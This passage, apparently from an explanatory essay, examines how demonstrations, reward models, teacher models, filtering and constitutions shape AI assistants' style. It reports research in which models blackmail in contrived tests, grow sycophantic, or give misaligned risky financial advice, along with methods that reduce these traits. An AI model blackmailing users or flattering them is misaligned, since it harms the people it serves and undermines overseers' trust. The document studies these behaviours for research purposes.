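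With 1,000 demonstrations per version, the number LIMA used, and 5,000 comparisons for each of the nine combinations, the experiment would need 3,000 demonstrations and 45,000 comparisons, far fewer than Meta commissioned for Llama 2.

The argument predicts different results for different features, so lists alone would not be enough. The researchers should also vary rules about length, which raters tend to care about, and about something like spelling, which they may not. If the argument is right, the writers' spelling rule should still affect the assistant's style after preference training, while their length rule may have little effect.

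Researchers should also record what happens at each step, such as how many pairs differ in the feature, how often raters choose the version their guidelines favour and how the reward model scores two answers that differ only in that feature. If the raters' rule failed, these measurements would show whether the raters had ignored it or the reward model hadn't learned it. Varying $\beta$ would show how much of the final difference came from amplification.

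Even this would not fully answer the outsider's question, because a rule can have a large effect that is hard to predict. The researchers could therefore give one group of people only the writers' guidelines for one of the assistants and another group only the raters' guidelines, then ask both to estimate how often that assistant uses lists or writes more than 200 words. The group with the smaller errors would have had the more useful guidelines. A third group should make the same estimates without guidelines, since people who have used other assistants may already expect long answers with bullet points.

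## What happens when models write the demonstrations and do the rating?

In recent pipelines, models do much of the writing and rating that people mostly did in earlier ones, and the two kinds of data have become harder to separate. A developer can use a model's highest-scoring answers as demonstrations, as Meta did for Llama 2. It can also copy answers from a stronger model, or have a model rate answers against written criteria. The guidelines given to human writers and raters then explain less of the assistant's style, so an outsider trying to account for that style also needs to know which models produced the data.

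### Preferences that return as demonstrations

SFT copies the frequencies in its data, but a reward model can change those frequencies first. Suppose a model uses lists in 20% of its answers and a reward model always scores a list above prose. If the model writes $n$ answers to each prompt and the developer keeps the best one, the kept answer has a list unless all $n$ were prose. The share of demonstrations with lists is therefore

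$$1 - 0.8^n$$

With five answers per prompt, this share is 67%. Ideal SFT reproduces it, so the model more than triples its use of lists through imitation alone. A second round would raise the share to 99.6%. Real reward models also score other qualities, which would slow the increase. Someone who read only the demonstrations would see no sign that an earlier preference had determined their layout.

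OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Much of the later increase came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in all other answers.

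The published part of the Nerdy instructions describes a playful mentor and doesn't mention creatures. But OpenAI had designed a reward to encourage this personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without those instructions.

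OpenAI then found many examples with creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a reward makes a word more common, the model's answers become demonstrations, and SFT makes the word more common still. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. The company therefore also added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

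OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that separates the effect of the SFT data from that of the reward. Still, someone who read the Nerdy instructions could have predicted a playful tone but not the goblins.

### A teacher's habits come with its answers

Other demonstrations come from a different model, usually a stronger one, which researchers call the teacher. For example, the answers in Olmo 3's reasoning demonstrations came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Zhao and colleagues, in their survey of post-training, describe this copying as a way to preserve useful behaviour and carry it from one model or stage to the next. It can also carry unwanted behaviour. In experiments with political opinion surveys, Liu and colleagues found that a student model picked up its teacher's leanings even when the teaching data contained no opinion questions.

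An obvious remedy is to remove the examples that show an unwanted trait. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* had traced most of Gemini's safety behaviour to pretraining and SFT, so the SFT data seemed a good place to intervene. In practice, filtering it often failed. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied three traits to find out why:

- Negative emotion, which Gemini expressed when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong.
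- Date confusion, in which Gemini doubted that the year was really 2026.
- Blackmail, in a highly contrived test where the model had an opportunity to commit it.

Only the first is close to style. The team considered seven explanations for the failure of filtering:

- Mild examples get past the filter, and the model generalises from them to stronger forms.
- The answers contain hidden traces of the teacher that can pass on unrelated traits when teacher and student share the same initial parameters. Researchers call this subliminal learning.
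- The model learned a Gemini character in pretraining, and some SFT data identifies it as Gemini.
- The SFT answers as a whole suggest a character that would have the trait, even without any direct example of it.
- The SFT prompts don't cover the relevant situation, so the model falls back on pretraining.
- Certain prompts encourage the trait, however good the answers are.
- Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data would remove it.

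To narrow these down, the team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied the source of the answers. The trained model showed date confusion and blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were Olmo 3's original answers. Results with answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 fit the same pattern. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and the source of the answers made little difference.

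The team then changed the answers to small groups of prompts. For date confusion, it selected 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, 540 where an answer involved role-play. Both traits followed the same pattern.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo 3's answers | Present |
| Olmo 3's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
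| Removed | Gemini's answers | Present |

Replacing the answers to a few hundred prompts removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Replacement gives the model something else to copy, while deletion leaves it with thousands of Gemini's other answers, which seem to pass on the trait. Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. It became more common after training on Gemini's answers to just 89 safety prompts, less than 1% of the data.

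Changing the teacher removed date confusion and blackmail, so pretraining can't have made them inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different initial parameters, which counts against subliminal learning. The three traits also responded differently, so a single Gemini character probably doesn't explain them all. The remaining explanations for date confusion and blackmail are mild examples or a character implied by the answers as a whole, and the team couldn't tell which was responsible. The work is preliminary, and Olmo 3 may have avoided blackmail only because it wasn't capable enough to notice the opportunity.

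### Filtering out bold text

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested data filtering on stylistic habits. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had been through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 SFT examples, using little compute. For each of seven habits, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling upset users that their feelings are valid, they used several methods to estimate which examples contributed most to the habit. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of those examples and trained the model again.

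For every habit except refusal, removing 10% of the examples this way worked no better than removing 10% at random. Although only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", removing 10% of the data did not make the model validate feelings less. The model also did not use bold text in fewer answers after the researchers stripped the bold marks from the training data.

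The methods could find harmful data when its effect was narrow. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and 18.7% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. Removing 6,000 examples chosen by a model judge reduced the rate to zero, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9%.

Their main explanation is that mid-training had already given the model several assistant-like characters, and almost any SFT data would bring one out. Training only on coding problems produced most of the same habits, although bold text and validation were weaker and refusal didn't increase. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validation, when they started from a checkpoint before mid-training. This fits the earlier finding that three examples in a prompt can bring out an assistant's style in a base model.

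It also weakens the case for writers' guidelines. Even if every writer obeyed a rule against bold text, the assistant might still use bold because of data from an earlier training stage. However, the result about bold text is surprising enough to need repeating in a full training run. Only 49% of the answers from Rosser and Lee's model passed a test of whether they were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model. Some of the measured changes in habit may therefore reflect how consistently the model acted as an assistant.

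Unwanted traits can be hard to remove from preference data too. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted traits in DPO data and then tried to prevent the model from learning them. Deleting the tokens that expressed a trait worked less reliably when the trait was broad and diffuse. A formal tone, for example, would probably be harder to delete than a favourite word because it affects nearly every sentence. Other methods, such as adjusting the reward, worked more consistently.

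### Do traits grow when models learn from their own output?

If one model's answers train the next, even a slight habit might grow with each generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this with seven traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. The trait closest to style was "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone. Others were behaviours or beliefs, such as sycophancy and pessimism about Nvidia's shares.

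The researchers first trained a model on a small set of examples with the trait. Each trained model then wrote the examples for the next round. In the SFT experiments, every round started again from the original model, so only the text carried over between rounds. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait out of 100, and the researchers counted the trait as growing if its score rose by at least 15 points by the fourth round or later.

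With SFT, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. Bliss remained steady for 20 rounds when there were enough examples. Traits rarely grew, and small changes could prevent it. A superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but almost disappeared when it had learned from 26. The researchers also took one of the runs where a trait had grown and repeated it ten times with new random seeds, and the trait didn't grow in any of the repeats.

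DPO produced growth across a wide range of settings. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, and training continued from the latest model. Sentences became much shorter, but the judge still found most answers coherent. When the researchers restarted DPO from the original model each round, growth mostly disappeared. The difference between SFT and DPO therefore depends partly on which model each round starts from.

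The reweighting formula helps to explain this. Suppose the odds of an effusive answer are twice as high in the latest model as in the original. If preferred answers come from the first and rejected answers from the second, the reward gap is $\ln 2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, ideal DPO would multiply the reference model's odds by

$$e^{(\ln 2)/0.1} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

A round that started from the original model would end at 1,024 times the original odds, and one that continued from the latest model would end at 2,048 times, so the trait should grow enormously in both cases. Since it mostly didn't grow after a restart, each round probably stopped well before the optimum, and small changes accumulated into a large one when training continued.

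This is a reason to be cautious about assistants that developers update repeatedly on user feedback. Roe and colleagues recommend watching for traits that people tend to rate highly, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. Their evidence comes from small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait. They also trained on the models' answers without a reward model to select the best ones. The goblins in OpenAI's case don't contradict their findings on SFT, because a reward had already made mentions of the creatures more common before the answers became demonstrations.

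### Written criteria in place of a rater's judgement

Developers now also turn written criteria directly into training signals. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe how OpenAI had a model generate conversations from descriptions of 15 traits and 12 subject areas. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a user wants to update the firmware of 620 warehouse robots shortly before a VIP visit. According to the criteria, the assistant should prefer the least risky workable plan and "state the residual risk plainly".

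Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of the ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations. The model's score on new tests of the same traits rose from 0.406 to 0.607, and it did better than a comparable model on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which measured honesty, safety and similar behaviour. The results show that detailed criteria can have broad effects. They don't show how such criteria affect style, even though a criterion such as "plainly" concerns style.

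Some preference data needs no rater. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a model answers each prompt once with instructions describing the desired trait and once without, and the first answer automatically counts as better. A rater's other priorities therefore can't override the preference for that trait. But as with Olmo 3's contrasting pairs, the labels also reward unintended differences between the answers, such as the greater length of those written to be honest.

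### Training on a constitution

Some developers publish a description of the character they want their assistant to have, which gives outsiders another kind of guideline to read. Anthropic released Claude's constitution, which is about 20,000 words long, in January 2026. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and answers and to rank possible answers, so models do both the writing and the rating, guided by the same text.

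The constitution is a limited predictor of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* warns that they may not always live up to the constitution, which Anthropic wrote for general-access models and which doesn't fully fit some specialised ones.

The best evidence on how such a document affects a model concerns safety behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from choosing unethical actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, and selecting transcripts by the score of Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. They then told the model that wrote the transcripts to consider its ethical obligations, and removed this instruction before training. The best version of this method reduced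 misbehaviour to about 3%.

A much smaller dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, did better still. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to match the relevant part of the constitution. Misbehaviour fell to about 1%, compared with 19% when the researchers skipped the rewriting. Having a model edit the demonstrations to follow a written guideline therefore had a large effect on behaviour. It is unknown whether rewriting for tone would carry over as well.

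Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on model-written documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the improvement from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This method puts the content of the guidelines into the training text, so the model doesn't have to infer it from examples, as it does when human writers are given guidelines.

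The documents a model is trained on before demonstrations can change what it learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to pro-American values. Both copies were then trained on identical demonstrations, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first favoured affordable options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. If style works similarly, the same short demonstrations could teach one model to be brief everywhere and another to be brief only with simple questions, depending on the explanation for brevity in its earlier training documents.

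In the same study, Li and colleagues compared rules with and without explanations. Models that had learned only five bare safety rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases. Adding detailed subrules reduced the rate to 12%, and explaining the reasons reduced it to 2%. A published document that gives reasons may therefore predict behaviour better than a bare list of rules, at least when the developer trains the model on it.

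Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score but not the results of broader audits. OpenAI had the opposite problem with the goblins, a habit it never intended, which spread beyond the personality it was rewarding. A published description of a model's character may therefore be a poor guide to where the intended style appears and what else the model picks up.

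### Are rules for model raters better predictors?

A rule about an easily checked feature, such as length or lists, probably predicts style better when a model applies it than when people do. The developer can test the model on pairs of answers that differ in only one feature and correct it before training. An outsider with the criteria and access to the same model could also have it compare sample answers and see which style it rates higher, which no outsider can do with a developer's contractors.

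Training can amplify raters' preferences so much that even a rule they often break determines the final style, so a rater that followed the rule more consistently would change little. Most of the uncertainty is about features that the rule doesn't mention, and a model rater may be worse on those. If a model rater chooses lists 75% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 Turbo did in the edited pairs, and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a list by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. In the earlier example, where raters chose lists 60% of the time, the multiplier was 58.

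A long document about character leaves more room for the rater's own stylistic tastes than short, specific criteria do, because it rarely settles details such as whether to use bullet points.

None of these studies gave human and model raters the same rule about a style feature and then counted how often that feature appeared in the assistants trained on their choices. Until one does, the main advantage of model raters is that others can test them. A leaked rubric would therefore be most useful with the name of the model that applied it, because an outsider could then measure any preferences of that model that the rubric leaves out.
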